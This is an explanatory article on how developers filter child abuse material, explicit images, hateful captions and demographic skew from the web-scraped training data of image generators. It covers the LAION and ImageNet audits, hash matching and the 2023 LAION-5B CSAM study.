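# Filtering harmful and biased images from training data, and releasing image generators in stages

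## How image generators learn from web images, and where harm can be stopped

An image generator, or text-to-image model, produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. Well-known examples are Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL·E. Developers train these models on millions or billions of captioned images, mostly from public web pages, and the public web contains child sexual abuse material, pornography, gore and racist abuse. Developers can use two practices to try to keep that material out of the generated images. Filtering removes it from the data before training. In a staged release, the developer opens the finished model to successively larger or less restricted groups, deciding between stages whether to continue, in order to find what the filters missed while few people have access.

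### From web pages to a training pool

Developers collect images in bulk, usually starting from Common Crawl, an organisation that has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot of some 3 billion pages about once a month. A web page's code contains a link to each image and often a short text, called alt text, that screen-reader software reads aloud to people who cannot see the image. Pairing the link with the alt text gives developers a captioned image without anyone having to caption it for them. They draw a model's training set from a collection of these pairs, called the training pool.

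The captions are often poor. Many site owners write alt text to rank higher in search results, and many write none. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text. Of the images with alt text, 10.9% had something useless, such as the word "blank".

Pool builders therefore need a machine to check whether the text fits the picture. They commonly use CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers and a text into another, and it is trained to make the two lists of a matching pair point in nearly the same direction. The CLIP score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Builders set a cut-off and drop every pair below it. Real pairs score low on this scale,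 so the cut-offs are stricter than they look. A score of 0.281 is enough to put a pair in the top 30% of a large web pool.

LAION-5B, from the non-profit LAION, is the best-known dataset made this way. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe discarding pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, then dropping English pairs with a CLIP score below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. The CLIP step alone removed around 90% of some 50 billion pairs and left 5.85 billion, 2.32 billion of them with English captions. LAION published the captions with links to the images, which users download themselves. It tried to filter out illegal images but kept offensive ones, and attached a score from a detector for NSFW content ("not safe for work", usually meaning sexual or nude images). The detector flagged about 3%. Schuhmann and colleagues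 recommended the dataset for academic research only, but Hong and colleagues point out that the developers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney trained on LAION data.

CommonPool, the second example, was built in a different order. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) created it for a data-filtering competition, described in *DataComp*. They extracted 88 billion link-caption pairs from eight years of Common Crawl, tried to download about 40 billion and got 16.8 billion. They then removed the roughly 19% of pairs whose caption or image their detectors flagged as NSFW. After they also removed near-copies of images in their test sets, 13.1 billion pairs remained, and they drew 12.8 billion of these at random without applying a CLIP cut-off. The headline sizes of the two collections are therefore not comparable, because LAION's 5.85 billion pairs were counted after CLIP filtering and CommonPool's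 12.8 billion before it. Keeping only the 30% of CommonPool pairs with the highest CLIP scores leaves 3.8 billion.

A CLIP score measures only how well a caption fits an image, so a pornographic image with an accurate caption passes easily. Hong and colleagues found large numbers of images from sexually explicit websites in CommonPool after both the NSFW and CLIP filters had run. They also found that CLIP filtering drops images of some groups of people more often than images of others.

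Both pools are several years old, but developers still use the method and much of the data. The generator in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image* (2026) learned from 137 million pairs, most of them from LAION's English part and a similar web collection called COYO-700M. *Mage-Flow* (2026) describes a pool of roughly 10 billion raw pairs from open datasets, cut to 1.3 billion. Developers now often have another model look at each image and write a new caption, and they select much harder for quality. Most images removed from a modern pool are removed because they are too small or look poor. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) cut 2.9 billion raw pairs to 103.8 million. A minimum resolution and a minimum "aesthetic score" had already reduced the LAION and COYO images to about 91 million before any new safety filter ran, and the safety filters then removed about 2.5 million from the merged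 pool.

### What the generator learns

Most current generators are diffusion models or close relatives. In standard training, the program adds random noise to an image, and the model predicts that noise from the noisy image and its caption. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise it predicts, step by step. This training does not reward decency or fairness. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, which describes how the company prepared the data for its 2022 generator, says that such models "attempt to match the distribution of their training data", biases included. If most of the pictures with "nurse" in the caption show women, most of the nurses the model draws will be women.

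Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) studied how closely gender bias in models follows the data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, they used software to label the perceived gender and race of some 200 million people in an earlier LAION dataset, then counted how often each gender appeared in images captioned with particular words. A straight-line fit on those counts predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in the CLIP and Stable Diffusion models they examined, which is a lot for so crude a measure but leaves room for other causes.

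The text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, also affects the output. Developers usually take an existing one, either the text half of CLIP or a language model, and keep it fixed while the rest of the generator trains. The encoder learned from other data, which didn't go through the image filter. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator with three different encoders on nearly 8 million images, after removing every image that their classifier flagged as unsafe. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine in ten of them designed to produce unsafe images. The share of unsafe results was 16.6% with an ordinary language-model encoder, 14.7% with CLIP, and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained to make it less sensitive to unsafe meanings.

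Even the best of the three models produced unsafe pictures from a training set with no flagged images. The likely reason is composition, a model's ability to combine things it has only seen separately. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) describes the general problem that training data often lacks certain combinations of concepts, even when it contains each concept separately. Generators must fill those gaps to be useful, because people ask for things like armchairs in the shape of apples, but the same ability can combine harmless parts into a harmful picture. Friedrich and colleagues reached this explanation by elimination and did not observe composition directly. When they discarded every image that any of four classifiers flagged, the unsafe share fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%, so overlooked images could not account for most of it.

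Image generators are limited in how well they can combine what they have learned, which affects what a filter can achieve. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small diffusion models from scratch on computer-drawn shapes, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The models learned to combine attributes such as colour and shape better from a few examples each of many combinations than from many examples of a few. Going beyond the range of the data was much harder. A model trained on circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels drew those sizes correctly every time and in-between sizes 96.8% of the time, but drew smaller or larger circles correctly only 51.5% of the time.

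Web photographs are far more complex than circles on a 64-pixel canvas, so the pattern may not carry over. If it does, filtering should help most when it removes a whole visual ingredient, such as what a naked body looks like, and least when the ingredients remain in thousands of harmless pictures. The results of Friedrich and colleagues fit this. Across their models, nudity and sexual content correlated most strongly with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no significant correlation.

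### How a filter decides

A filter is a rule or model that decides which image-caption pairs to remove before training. Many filters use a classifier, a model that gives an image or text a score for belonging to a category, such as "sexual". The threshold is the score above which the filter removes an item. Recall is the share of truly harmful items the filter catches. Precision is the share of removed items that are harmful.

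Recall and precision can be measured for any detector, including the one Gadre and colleagues used to find and blur faces for privacy. When they checked it by hand on 3,293 images, it caught 90.5% of the images with visible faces (its recall), and 75.9% of the images it flagged really contained a face (its precision). They accepted the false alarms because a needless blur doesn't harm privacy the way a missed face does.

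Lowering a classifier's threshold raises recall but lowers precision, because the filter catches more explicit images but also flags more harmless ones, such as beach photographs. On a sample of 40,000 images, one NSFW image classifier flagged 7.2% at a threshold of 0.3 and 14.4% at 0.1. Even a filter with high recall can miss many explicit images in a dataset as large as LAION-5B. If the 3% of LAION-5B with an NSFW flag, about 175 million images, were all explicit, a filter with 99% recall would leave 1.75 million of them in.

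### Four kinds of harmful material

The word "harmful" covers at least four different problems here, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Even a few illegal images are a problem, above all child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The law forbids holding or sharing them, so a developer cannot collect examples and train a classifier in the usual way. The main tool is hash matching, which compares digital fingerprints of files with lists of fingerprints of known illegal files, compiled by child-protection organisations. After an outside researcher found links to CSAM in LAION-5B, LAION (2024) removed the matching links without opening them and concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough for this material.

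Explicit or violent images are mostly legal, and image classifiers are a natural way to find them because the harmful content is visible in the picture. Deciding which ones to filter out is a matter of policy. Friedrich and colleagues stress that "unsafe" in their results is defined by the rules of their four classifiers, which differ from any legal definition, so a low unsafe score is not evidence that a model produces no illegal images.

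A racist or sexist label or caption may be attached to an ordinary portrait, so that the harm is entirely in the text. An image classifier will pass the picture, so the developer has to check or replace the text. Gadre and colleagues ran their captions through Detoxify, a classifier for toxic comments, and found that it performed poorly on innuendo, acronyms and multilingual text. Using machine-written captions removes more of the web's wording, but not always all of it. *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion-Image*, for example, keeps some original captions where the CLIP score is high.

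The last problem is a skewed picture of who does what, which can arise even if no single pair is at fault. Girrbach and colleagues found that men and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern appear with crime-related content more often than chance would predict, though each of those images might be an accurate news photograph. Because the harm comes from the proportions, the remedy has to change them, by adding images or by reweighting, which makes some training images count more than others. Aubin and colleagues audited about 5 million of their images and found that European and North American settings dominate and that the lightest and darkest skin tones are scarce. They suggested that users reweight the data with the help of the team's annotations. A filter aimed at one of the other three problems can worsen this one if it removes some groups more often than others.

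### Where a developer can act

A developer can intervene at four points. The first is the data, which can be filtered, recaptioned or reweighted. The second is training, which includes the choice of text encoder and any fine-tuning, meaning further training of the finished model on a smaller set of images. The third is the running system, where prompts and outputs can be checked. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* lists ChatGPT's refusal to write image prompts in some sensitive contexts as one safeguard, and Aubin and colleagues advise anyone who deploys a model trained on their data to add a classifier on the outputs, because no safety filter catches everything. The fourth is access, which covers who may use the model, under what conditions, and whether they can download it. Staged release belongs to this fourth point, and it complements filtering because a filter can only target harms that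 someone anticipated, while a limited release gives other people a chance to find more.

Harm can also be stopped at three later points, but OpenAI gave a practical reason for filtering DALL·E 2's training data first. A developer can always teach a model more later by fine-tuning it on additional images, but removing what it has already learned is much harder. OpenAI therefore set its filter thresholds to favour recall over precision, so that they caught more of the harmful images but also removed more harmless ones. The filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not break the company's content policy. This was a real loss, but later fine-tuning could reverse it.

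The argument is stronger for open weights, which anyone can download, run and change. Checks on prompts and outputs offer little protection there because, as Friedrich and colleagues note, users can remove them. What the developer did to the data and training is harder to undo, but anyone who downloads the model can easily train it further, including to restore what the filter removed. A developer who finds a problem during a limited release can still close access or retrain the model. Once the weights are public, the developer can only publish a better version and hope that people switch.

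## Racist and sexist labels and captions: finding them, removing them, and what removal cannot reach

Before developers can filter a dataset, they have to find out what is in it. The usual method is an audit, in which auditors search systematically for a specified kind of harmful content and count what they find. Millions of images are too many to check one by one, so auditors use software to narrow the search and then check the most suspicious images by eye. Researchers developed this method on image-recognition datasets, in which each picture has a short label from a fixed list instead of a caption.

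### How an audit works

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, set out a template for audits using the best-known part of ImageNet, about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They ran existing models over the images to estimate how many people each one showed, how old they looked, whether they looked male or female, and how sexual the image was (its NSFW score), then averaged the results within each category. Five categories, all clothing such as bikinis and miniskirts, had notably high average NSFW scores, between 0.61 and 0.86. People then checked the suspicious images by hand and confirmed 62 that were pornographic, showed exposed private parts, or were voyeuristic shots of women who had not consented. That number is a minimum, because they looked mainly at images the software had flagged. Prabhu and Birhane published the results on a one-page "dataset audit card"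 and proposed that dataset makers release such a card, listing known faults, with their data.

They also examined 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection by researchers at MIT and New York University that nobody had audited before. They used no image software and simply went through the labels, counting the images under the offensive ones. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported nearly 2,000 images under a single racial slur. The slurs came from WordNet, a database of English words that linguists and psychologists at Princeton began in 1985. The creators of Tiny Images had taken tens of thousands of nouns from WordNet, automatically run each one through image search engines, and stored the results under that noun. There are good reasons to list slurs in a dictionary, but this process made them labels on photographs of real people.

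Prabhu and Birhane had asked for the offensive categories to be removed. In mid-2020, after the press reported on their preprint, the dataset's creators withdrew all of it and asked everyone to delete their copies. The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic slurs* (2020) reproduced their reasons. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels and often hard for people to recognize, so even inspecting all of them by hand could not guarantee that every offensive one was removed. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) concludes from the case that a small number of bad items can cancel the advantage of a dataset's size. By that standard, no web-scale training pool would be usable, and in practice developers have settled for reducing the number of bad items.

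### Cleaning up ImageNet's categories for people

The full ImageNet is much larger than the 1,000-category part, with 14 million images in 21,841 categories. Its categories also come from WordNet, and 2,832 of them are kinds of people. In 2009 its makers removed every category whose WordNet definition contained a warning such as "derogatory" or "slur", but WordNet had not marked every offensive term. For *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues, including some of ImageNet's creators, went through the people categories again by hand.

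Twelve graduate students in the team's department judged the categories. They came from four countries and included men and women and "a handful of racial groups". They marked each category "offensive", "sensitive" or "safe". "Offensive" meant offensive in any context, as with slurs and profanity. "Sensitive" meant not insulting in itself but potentially offensive if misapplied, as with religions, nationalities and sexual orientations. Everything else was "safe". The instructions were to read the definition first, because "lightweight" can mean a wrestler or a person of no importance, and to mark a category as unsafe when in doubt. Every category on the answer sheet started as "offensive" and stayed that way unless a student changed it.

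The students marked 1,593 of the 2,832 categories as unsafe, with 600,040 images in them. Of these categories, 438 were offensive in any context and 1,155 were sensitive, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist" (The Art Newspaper, 2019), though people often quote the total as the number of offensive categories. Excluding both kinds makes sense for a recognition model, which would apply these labels to strangers based on a photograph. But someone may reasonably ask an image generator for a picture of a Zen Buddhist, and a developer who deleted every caption with a sensitive word would end up with a model that draws some groups badly or not at all. *TIDIER* (2026), which describes a system for detecting and repairing hateful content in generated images, warns that suppressing too much can harm the groups the system is meant to protect. It also acknowledges that its judgements about harm come mostly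 from English-language sources and may not hold elsewhere.

Yang and colleagues then asked whether the remaining 1,239 categories could be shown in a picture. Nothing visible identifies a philanthropist, for example. For such words a search engine returns the most distinctive images, so the pictures for "Bahamian" mostly showed people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions. Crowd workers rated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how easily each word called up a mental image, and only 158 categories averaged 4 or more. The measure is imperfect, since "daughter" scored 5.0 although a daughter looks like any other girl or woman. The team recommended training only on the 158. In the end ImageNet (2021) announced the removal of 2,702 people categories, which leaves 130.

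The clean-up did not touch the 1,000-category part, which has only three categories for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Prabhu and Birhane had found their 62 images in that part, filed under harmless words for clothing. Checking labels would not find such images, so someone also has to check the pictures.

### Measuring hate in captions

Web captions are harder to audit than labels. Two billion captions are too many to read by hand, as twelve students could do with 2,832 categories, and a caption can be hateful without containing a slur. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) therefore used a classifier to compare LAION-400M, a dataset of some 400 million image-caption pairs, with its successor LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B. They drew 3.2 million captions at random from the first and 12.8 million from the second, and ran them through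 pysentimiento, an open-source tool trained to detect misogyny and racism. The tool gives each caption separate probabilities of being hateful, targeting particular people, and being aggressive.

Their measure, the Hate Content Rate, is the percentage of captions whose score exceeds a threshold *t*:

Hate Content Rate(*t*) = 100 × (captions scoring above *t*) ÷ (captions sampled)

In the main comparison, a caption counted as hateful if any of its three scores was above 0.5. The rate was 0.298% in LAION-400M and 0.344% in LAION-2B-en, a rise of 0.046 percentage points. The paper's summary reports that hateful content "increased by nearly 12%", which is a relative increase. That figure is deliberately cautious because it compares the bottom of LAION-2B-en's 95% confidence interval with the top of LAION-400M's. The central estimates show a relative increase of about 15%.

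The difference is small but statistically solid, and in datasets this large even a small rate amounts to a lot of text, about 1.2 million captions in the smaller dataset and 8 million in the larger. The cause of the difference is less clear. Birhane and colleagues present it as an effect of scale, but they compared only two datasets, which differ in more than size. LAION also relaxed its CLIP cut-off from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger one. The researchers themselves suggest this as a possible cause, and add that LAION may have drawn more on poorer parts of Common Crawl.

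The rate itself is also less certain than the difference between the datasets, because the tool makes mistakes. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), a longer version of the study, lists some captions with their scores. One, a joke begging someone to tell a man to burn his trousers, scored 0.517 for aggression, high enough to count towards the rate. If such false alarms are equally common in both datasets, the comparison still holds, but anyone using the tool to delete captions would delete the joke too. Hate classifiers can also be biased. Birhane and colleagues cite research in which such classifiers flagged tweets in African-American English as abusive far more often than other tweets, and they knew of no test of how pysentimiento handles different varieties of English.

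### Why an image filter leaves hateful text in place

LAION's classifier calculates its NSFW score from the image alone, so a slur in the caption does not affect the score. Birhane and colleagues found that NSFW scores correlated only weakly with scores for hateful text (0.23) and aggressive text (0.08) in the captions, on a scale where 0 is no correlation and 1 is a perfect one.

Of the captions beside images with an NSFW score of 0.5 or higher, 6.25% scored above 0.5 for hate, compared with 0.24% of the other captions. Removing the explicit images therefore removes some hateful text. But if those images make up about 3% of the data, the share that LAION's detector flagged in LAION-5B, more than half of the hateful captions would remain. These include captions Birhane and colleagues found that describe sexual violence against women but are attached to inoffensive pictures.

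They recommend filtering text and images together. They also want dataset makers to publish the raw scores instead of a yes-or-no tag, so that someone training a model to illustrate children's stories can set a stricter threshold than someone making stock photographs. The other remedy is to replace the captions. When Girrbach and colleagues had a model describe the people in LAION-400M, its descriptions contained few crime-related words and were positive in tone overall. New captions can remove the insults, but they don't change the pictures or the numbers of men and women in each kind of picture.

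*On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* also tested models that match images with text, trained on either the smaller or the larger dataset, by having them sort photographs of faces into "human being" and seven offensive classes. Among models of the same size and design, those trained on the larger dataset classified faces as "human being" half as often. They matched Black women's faces with "criminal" twice as often, and Black men's five times as often. The study does not trace the cause, but the larger dataset's extra 46 flagged captions per 100,000 seem far too few to account for that change. Ordinary captions in skewed proportions are a likelier source, so those proportions may matter more than the insults.

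### Why removal cannot correct a stereotype

A filter that checks each image-caption pair separately can remove insulting captions, but it misses stereotypes because they are patterns across the whole dataset and no single pair is objectionable.

A filter changes the proportion of men and women in a pool of pictures only if it removes one group at a higher rate than the other. In an invented example, a pool contains 1,000 pictures captioned "CEO", 850 of men and 150 of women. All are ordinary business portraits, so a filter for offensive images removes none of them, and the share of women stays at 15%. If the filter were too strict and wrongly removed a tenth of each group, 765 men and 135 women would remain, and the share would still be 15%.

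To balance the set, the developer has to remove or reweight pictures that have nothing wrong with them. Removing 700 pictures of men leaves 150 of each sex but discards 70% of the data. Reweighting keeps every picture and counts each picture of a woman about 5.7 times (850 ÷ 150) in training. Anything peculiar to those 150 pictures, such as a style of office or one much-photographed person, then also counts about 5.7 times.

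Yang and colleagues ran into the same difficulties with real data. They had crowd workers label the gender, skin colour and age of the people in 100 images from each of 139 ImageNet categories. On average, only 6.2% of images in a category showed someone with dark skin, but for "rapper" the figure was 66.4%. The researchers proposed an online tool that would balance a category by removing images of the over-represented group. They estimated that it could work for gender in 131 of the 139 categories, for skin colour in 117 and for age in 81. In the rest, some groups had too few images. They balanced only one attribute at a time because balancing gender and skin colour together would leave very few images.

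They left the choice of target proportions to the user. Someone who wants a recognition model to be equally accurate for men and women would use equal numbers of each, while someone who wants the pictures to match the real workforce would use census figures. These aims conflict for most occupations, and measuring the data cannot settle which is right.

### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Balancing a dataset requires knowing who is in its images. Crowd workers could label 13,900 ImageNet images, but LAION-400M has hundreds of millions, so Girrbach and colleagues built an automatic labeling procedure.

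The researchers used an object detector to draw a box around every person it found, which produced 277 million boxes. They discarded those with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size software's gender labels no longer reliably matched human judgements, and 200 million were left. Three vision-language models then labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. From the boxes on which all three models agreed, the researchers built a training set of 100,000 and used it to train a small, fast classifier that could label the rest. For the rarer "mixed" label, they also accepted agreement between two of the three models. For race and ethnicity, they used seven categories and "unclear". They found candidate images by searching captions for related countries and terms, and kept only those on which all three models agreed.

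About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% women. People the classifier labels as White make up about 28%, four times as many as the next largest group, and for more than half of the boxes it found no clear sign of race or ethnicity. To test for harmful associations, Girrbach and colleagues collected every image whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in them with the dataset as a whole:

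| Perceived group | Change in share among images with crime-related captions |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People perceived as Middle Eastern thus appear near such words about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict. These figures can include people whom the captions don't accuse, such as a lawyer photographed outside a court, because the word list contains "prosecution" and "acquittal" as well as "murderer". A model that learns from co-occurrence can pick up the association whether or not the caption accuses the person pictured.

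A further analysis used machine-written descriptions of each person to find the topics most closely tied to each group. These included firearms and the military for Middle Eastern men, basketball and assault for Black men, and beauty pageants and flowers for White women. Some of these associations come from the method itself. The classifier learned to label people "Middle Eastern" partly from images whose captions named Middle Eastern countries, so it may rely on clothing and setting, which then reappear as topics.

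### How much of a model's bias the data predicts

Girrbach and colleagues based their estimate that the data predicts 60–70% of the gender bias on more than 2,000 words for roles and kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of images with that word in the caption that showed women, leaving out images with both men and women. They then generated 100 pictures for each word with two early versions of Stable Diffusion and calculated the share of women again. A straight line relating the two shares explained 64% of the variation between words for one version and 63% for the other. For CLIP models the figure was 57% to 71%, depending on which photographs the researchers used to probe them.

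This correlation is strong evidence that skewed words lead to skewed pictures, but nobody retrained a model on balanced data to check whether the bias would disappear. The researchers also used LAION-400M as a stand-in for LAION-5B, parts of which the Stable Diffusion models were trained on. Curved lines fitted only slightly better than straight ones. They suspect that much of the remaining bias arises indirectly, when a word picks up a gender from other words that often appear beside it. They could not repeat the analysis for race, because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White.

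A close fit also leaves open whether models exaggerate the bias they learn. If the share of women always fell by half between the data and the generated pictures, the data would predict the output perfectly and the model would still be making the imbalance worse. Researchers call this bias amplification, and Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured it for 62 occupations. They generated 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with training images whose captions named the occupation. If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and *T* the percentage in the training images, then

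amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones. The training images were therefore 25 points from an even split and the generated ones 40, an amplification of 15 points. The average amplification across occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which seems to show clearly that the model made the bias worse.

Most of it came from the comparison. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected: 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had a caption that gave the gender, against 30% of the pictures of male mechanics. A prompt that just asks for a mechanic resembles the captions without a gender word, and the pictures with those captions are more heavily male. Among engineers whose captions did not give a gender, only 10% were women, exactly the share that the model drew. Seshadri and colleagues repeated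 the measurement with texts that matched more and more closely:

| Comparison | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions closest in wording to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Closest captions, without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure slightly understates the amplification, because many of those captions state the gender and the model follows them. For captions that don't state it, amplification was 2.05 points. With more natural prompts asking for "a portrait photo", 8.72 points remained unexplained even after both corrections, and Seshadri and colleagues could not separate out the influence of the CLIP text encoder, whose training data is not public. Prompt wording generally had a large effect. For example, the model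 usually showed a man for a "portrait photo of an attorney" but a woman for an attorney "at work".

Their result changes what a developer should balance, even though the model's output is just as skewed and a user who asks for an engineer still gets a man nine times out of ten. Suppose that, of the 150 women in the invented pool, 100 have the caption "female CEO" and 50 just "CEO", while all 850 men have just "CEO". Counting every woman 5.7 times balances the pool as a whole. But among the pictures captioned just "CEO", which best match a plain request for a CEO, the 50 women now count as 283 against 850 men, or 25%. To balance those pictures, the developer would have to count each of the 50 women 17 times or rewrite the captions. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble what users actually type.

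### Objections to labelling people by machine

All of this work depends on software that guesses people's gender or race from a picture. Prabhu and Birhane used gender classifiers in their audit even though they called gender classification from appearance "scientifically flawed" and open to systematic abuse. Girrbach and colleagues answer the main objections to such software at length.

Girrbach and colleagues agree that a picture cannot show a person's gender, so they describe their labels as perceived gender, for use in statistics about groups and never as facts about individuals. This works well for tracing stereotypes, which depend on how people look to others. It works less well for non-binary people, whom the male-or-female labels leave out. Girrbach and colleagues defend using only two labels on the grounds that current models almost never recognise non-binary expression and that,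 in one large dataset, human annotators used the non-binary label for fewer than 1% of people. They concede that their choice adds to the erasure of non-binary people from such data.

Labelling race is a more basic problem because race is a social category with no clear genetic boundaries. The seven groups mix skin colour ("Black"), geography ("Southeast Asian") and ethnicity ("Hispanic"). Applying official-looking labels to 200 million people may make these groups seem more real than they are. Girrbach and colleagues reply that image models have already learned racial stereotypes, and that nobody can trace those stereotypes to the data without labelling the visual cues that people associate with race.

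The labelling models also learned from web data, so they may share the biases they are used to measure. To check this, two people labelled 648 of the images by hand. On gender, the classifier never confused male with female, though it sometimes guessed from clothing when the person was mostly hidden. On race and ethnicity, Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.64 between classifier and human and 0.65 between the two humans. The classifier is about as good as a person at this task, but people often disagree on it. The racial findings are therefore much less reliable than the gender ones, especially for groups that the annotators themselves mixed up, such as Latino and Middle Eastern people. Training on images where three models agree may also have taught the classifier the most stereotypical appearance of each group.

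The last objection is that a tool that sorts people by race could serve surveillance as easily as research. Girrbach and colleagues published the boxes and descriptions openly, but share the gender and race labels and the classifiers only on request and under terms of use. Yang and colleagues decided not to release the labels of individual ImageNet pictures, because a wrong label could distress the person in the photograph. They also designed their balancing tool to leave out a random tenth of the smaller group, so that nobody could infer a person's label from their picture being missing. Withholding the labels protects the people in the pictures, but prevents outside researchers from using the labels to measure how often a recognition model fails for each group.

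## Child sexual abuse material: matching known images, and the proposal to keep children out of the data

An audit of labels or captions ends with people looking at the suspicious images. The law bars almost everyone from doing this with child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that each viewing also harms the child again. The people who assemble training data therefore need a way to remove these images without looking at them.

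### How hash matching works

A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from a file by a fixed procedure, so that the same file always produces the same hash. Hash matching splits the work between an organisation that may lawfully examine the images and a curator who may not:

1. Analysts at a child-protection organisation examine an image and confirm that it is illegal. The main ones are the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States.
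2. The organisation computes the image's hash and adds it to a list. Nobody can rebuild the picture from something so short, so the organisation can share the list with companies and researchers.
3. The curator's software computes a hash for every image in the training pool by the same procedure.
4. The software compares the two sets of hashes and removes every image that matches. The curator reports the match without opening the file.

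The simplest hashes are exact, or cryptographic. One common type, MD5, turns any file into 32 characters. Accidental false matches almost never happen, but if anyone re-saves the picture or changes one pixel, the hash changes completely and the altered copy goes undetected. Software can also hash a web address, which lets a curator remove a link without downloading anything.

A perceptual hash describes how a picture looks. In a simple version, the software shrinks the image to a small grey grid and records whether each square is lighter or darker than average, which gives a row of ones and zeros. A photograph and a smaller copy of it produce nearly the same row. The software counts the positions where two rows differ and declares a match if there are few enough. Allowing more differences catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches. Microsoft's PhotoDNA and Meta's PDQ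 are well-known perceptual hashing systems. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends this kind of matching because it still works on resized or compressed files. The guide also warns that a developer needs both matching software and a list of hashes, and that not every service provides both.

Neither kind of hash can find an abuse image that no organisation has listed yet. The British border force, for example, scans phones for files in a national police database. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) acknowledges that the scan will miss newly made material that the police have not yet added to the database.

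### The Stanford study of LAION-5B

The best-known search for CSAM in a training pool is *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), which David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse of the internet, published in December 2023. Thiel searched LAION-5B using four methods. Perceptual and exact hash matching found known images. Classifiers and nearest-neighbour queries, which look up the items most similar to a given one, found new candidates, which outside organisations then checked. Thiel counted 3,226 suspected items, of which outside organisations validated 1,008.

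The researchers did this without viewing any abuse content. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they reported the web addresses to NCMEC and C3P, and C3P confirmed matches where it could. The images came from a wide range of sources, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites, so a curator could not have avoided them by blocking a few notorious websites.

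The 1,008 validated links were about one in every 5.8 million. The study does not establish how much so few pictures affected a model such as Stable Diffusion. The files still had to be removed, because every copy is illegal and depicts a real child.

### The withdrawal and the clean-up

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect material. Stanford had not contacted LAION, which learned of the study from Bloomberg journalists one day before publication. By LAION's account, Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. LAION complained about this and argued that researchers should follow the custom in computer security of telling the responsible organisation about a flaw first and giving it time to act. Earlier notice would have let LAION stop distributing the links sooner, but it would have done much less about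 the copies that others had already downloaded.

The clean-up took until August 2024. LAION happened to have exact hashes for the images in LAION-5B, which it had computed in early 2023 because other researchers had shown that someone could tamper with a dataset of links by replacing the images behind them. It could now compare those hashes with lists from IWF, C3P and Thiel without opening any suspect links.

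| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matching links in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All lists, counting each link once | | 2,236 |

The two child-protection organisations supplied 16.2 million hashes. The three counts of matches add up to 2,861, but the total is 2,236 links because some matched more than one list. LAION removed all of them, including the 1,008 from the Stanford study. It also removed links matching 399 that Human Rights Watch had reported for possibly exposing children's private information, although it could confirm the problem in only some of them. The new version, Re-LAION-5B, has about 5.5 billion pairs. Nearly all of the reduction came from a separate filter for sexual content.

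### Is 2,236 an upper bound?

LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the number of links to CSAM known to its partners. It argues that child-protection organisations work to have known images taken offline, so many of the matched links must be dead. Stanford had found 1,008 live ones, which suggests that the other 1,228 were dead. LAION concludes that its count refutes claims of "many thousands" of such links.

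The first part of the argument holds for someone who downloads the images today, but not for a copy made in 2022, when more of the links still worked. Except for one match on a web address, LAION found its matches by comparing hashes of image files, so those files were still online when it computed the hashes in early 2023. So for old copies of the dataset, 2,236 is closer to a minimum.

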